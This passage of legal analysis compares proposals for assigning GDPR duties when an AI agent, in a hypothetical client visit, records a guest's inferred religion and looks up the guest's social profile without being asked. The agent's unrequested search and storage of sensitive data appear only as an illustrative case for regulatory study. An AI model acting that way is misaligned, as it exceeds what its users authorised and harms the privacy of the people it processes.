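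Neither model fits the client visit well. A bank can insist on special terms, but a consultancy with 20 staff has little chance of getting them, so the law would have to impose them on providers. The test for direct supervision is danger to a whole financial system, which a record of one guest's religion does not pose.

Reed and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Foreign governments may resist rules for their companies, and suppliers could face contradictory demands from many national regulators. Regulators may also lack the necessary expertise, which may exist only among the staff of the major AI providers. Reed and colleagues suggest that the law might therefore require those providers to analyse the risks, but the providers would then be judging products they profit from.

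More fundamentally, the four criteria can point to different companies. The model developer may know most about unwanted inferences, while the agent provider controls the memory and the consultancy controls access to the mail. A court can weigh these factors after damage has occurred, but a company needs to know its duties before it sells or uses the agent.

### The precedent of search engines

Existing law contains part of this idea. Four people in France asked Google to remove links from the results for searches on their names. As the CJEU's press release *The prohibition on processing certain categories of sensitive personal data* (2019) explains, the Court held in their case (C-136/17) that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to search engines too, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google therefore doesn't have to check every page on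 the web beforehand. According to 5RB's *(1) GC (2) AF (3) BH (4) ED v CNIL* (2019), a controller's full obligations bind a search engine only when someone asks it to remove a link.

In the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July, the Board applies this ruling to companies that copy web pages to train AI models. Such a company can hardly avoid collecting some sensitive data. The Board thinks the ruling may help it if four conditions hold:

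- its processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways;
- it collects sensitive data only incidentally, despite measures to avoid them;
- it cannot readily tell beforehand whether the material contains such data;
- it takes the measures within its power to prevent the data from spreading.

These measures cover the model's whole life. The company must filter out unsuitable sources before collection and delete sensitive data as soon as it identifies them. During development, it must test whether outsiders can extract such data from the model. Whoever uses the model in an AI system must monitor the output and strengthen the filters if sensitive data appear. The company must be able to demonstrate that these measures work. The Board stresses that the ruling is not a general exemption.

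Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026, also published in the National Law Review) objects that a search engine can always undo the harm, whereas a trained model retains data in its weights and filters only keep the data out of its output. It argues that giving a company credit for filters rewards it for its effort rather than for reducing the effect on people.

This objection is good for training data but weaker for the client visit, because someone can delete the guest's religion from the agent's memory. The comparison with a search engine fails there for two other reasons. First, people can search for their own names and see what Google shows, but the guest can't see the agent's memory and so has no reason to make a request. Second, when the Court limited Google's duties, the websites remained responsible for what they had published. If the law limited the consultancy's duties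 to what the consultancy can do, nobody would have the remaining duties unless the law gave them to the agent provider. The ruling supports limiting a controller's duties, but not transferring them to a supplier.

A draft amendment to the GDPR has the same gap, because it would lighten the consultancy's burden without giving the provider a corresponding duty. The March text in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026) would add an exception for sensitive data that remain in AI systems although the controller doesn't need them. The exception would take account of the controller's ability to find and remove the data. The controller would have to try to avoid such data and remove any it identified. If removal took disproportionate effort, it would have to keep them out of the system's output. The exception would cover the operation of AI systems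 as well as their development, so the consultancy might be able to rely on it for the inference about religion.

### Limiting what people may delegate

Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" system that authorises tasks in stages according to their operational risk. In the client visit, for example, the agent might compare hotels freely but need the employee's approval for a non-refundable booking. They also propose a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent, which could include dismissing an employee.

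The GDPR already sets one limit on delegation. As Bristows explains, Article 22 forbids decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or the law authorises it. Britain now applies the ban only to decisions that use special category data.

Hacker and Holweg focus mainly on the AI Act and contract law and leave data protection aside. Their proposal would have to be extended to cover saving a guest's religion or looking at a profile, because these are not legal acts and neither is normally a decision that Article 22 covers. Lawmakers could, for instance, forbid agents from saving special category data unless the deployer has deliberately allowed it, and require approval before an agent looks up a named person in a source the user didn't choose.

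### Binding the makers of products

Germany's federal government and data protection authorities want data protection law to apply to manufacturers and providers of hardware and software. The government included the idea in its modernisation agenda of 4 December 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *German Government Proposes GDPR Reform to Shift Responsibility to Manufacturers*. Eight days later the DSK, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, supported it in its resolution *DSGVO-Reform* (2025). The DSK had made a similar proposal in 2019.

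The DSK argues that the duty of data protection by design in Article 25 is really aimed at makers, and proposes extending it to them. Makers would issue declarations of conformity that their customers could rely on, as under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The DSK's *Stellungnahme zum Digital Fitness Check* (2026) goes further and asks for all the principles in Article 5(1) to bind makers. Makers would also supply standard information for customers' processing records and impact assessments, and customers would only have to adapt it to their own situation.

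One proposed change would move duties to the companies that make the basic design decisions. If 10,000 small firms use the same agent, each of them now has to discover that the agent may record people's religion, whereas the provider could change one default for all of them.

However, a maker cannot apply every principle alone. The provider of a general-purpose agent can offer a retention setting, but it doesn't know whether a given firm needs dietary information for two days or for a year. In its 2025 resolution, the DSK expected few additional duties for makers because the Cyber Resilience Act already imposes most of them. That expectation is less plausible for the 2026 version, since lawfulness and purpose limitation have little to do with product security.

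In its comments in the Council, Germany proposed extending Article 25 to processors as an interim step. This would cover a provider that hosts the consultancy's agent, but not the maker of an agent that runs only on the customer's computers.

### The inferred religion

The following comparison assumes that the provider hosts the agent and that lawmakers extend the limits on delegation to data processing.

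| Proposal | Who would owe what | Could they do it? | Could the guest find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed joint control | Consultancy and agent provider: a legal ground and an exception for religious data, and an answer to the guest | They could delete the record, but hardly justify it | Consultancy: yes. Provider: through the consultancy |
| Duties by capacity | Consultancy: use the memory settings. Provider: supply them. Model developer: warn of known risks | Yes, if the law specifies the measures | Consultancy: yes. The others: with difficulty |
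| Limits on delegation | Consultancy: keep the saving of sensitive data off. Provider: build the block | Mostly, though a block can miss indirect wording | Consultancy: yes |
| Duties on makers | Provider: sell the agent with such records switched off and document the risk | Yes, with the same weakness | Only if the consultancy names the product |

Placing legal duties on the makers of agents would work best here, because the harm came from a general decision about what the agent remembers. The provider can change that decision without knowing who the guest is, and the consultancy can still answer a complaint. Making the provider a joint controller would push it towards the same change only indirectly.

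The guest's right to compensation depends on how lawmakers draft the duty. Article 82 covers only controllers and processors, so a new duty for makers would not by itself let the guest sue a maker that was neither. Under Germany's interim step, a provider that shipped a careless default setting would breach a duty that processors themselves owe, and the guest could probably claim compensation directly from the provider.

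A technical limit cannot solve everything, because the agent still has to tell the hotel about the kosher meal. Reed and colleagues suggest judging an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a person would in the same situation. A competent assistant would order the meal without adding the guest's religion to a file, so under this standard the agent clearly should do the same.

### The unrequested search

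| Proposal | Who would owe what | Could they do it? | Could the guest find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed joint control | Consultancy and provider: answer for the search | They could pay and delete the results, but not give a reason for the search | Only after learning of the search |
| Duties by capacity | Consultancy: use any block the product offers. Provider: offer one | Yes | Only after learning of the search |
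| Limits on delegation | Provider: make the agent ask. Consultancy: decide, and inform the guest | Yes | Yes, if the consultancy informs the guest |
| Duties on makers | Provider: restrict sources by default | Yes, but it can't judge whether a search suits the visit | Only after learning of the search |

The human standard is less useful for this step because some human assistants look up a visitor before a meeting. Whether they should depends on what they want to know.

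Requiring approval addresses this directly. If the agent has to ask an employee whether it may look up a guest and for what purpose, the employee chooses the purpose and the consultancy is clearly the controller. If the agent searches without asking, the provider has failed to build a limit that the law required. The consultancy would also learn of the search beforehand and could tell the guest about it, which none of the other proposals ensures. Approval works only if requests are rare enough for the employee to read them.

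Even then, the guest depends on the consultancy's honesty. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that would link every AI system to an identified legal person. Before an agent acted, software would check whether its instructions and contracts allowed the action, and organisations dealing with the agent could verify its authority. The social network could then identify the consultancy and, if the law required it, tell the guest whose agent had viewed the profile. But the register would help the guest only if the network passed this information on. The register would also let websites track which organisations were interested in which people.
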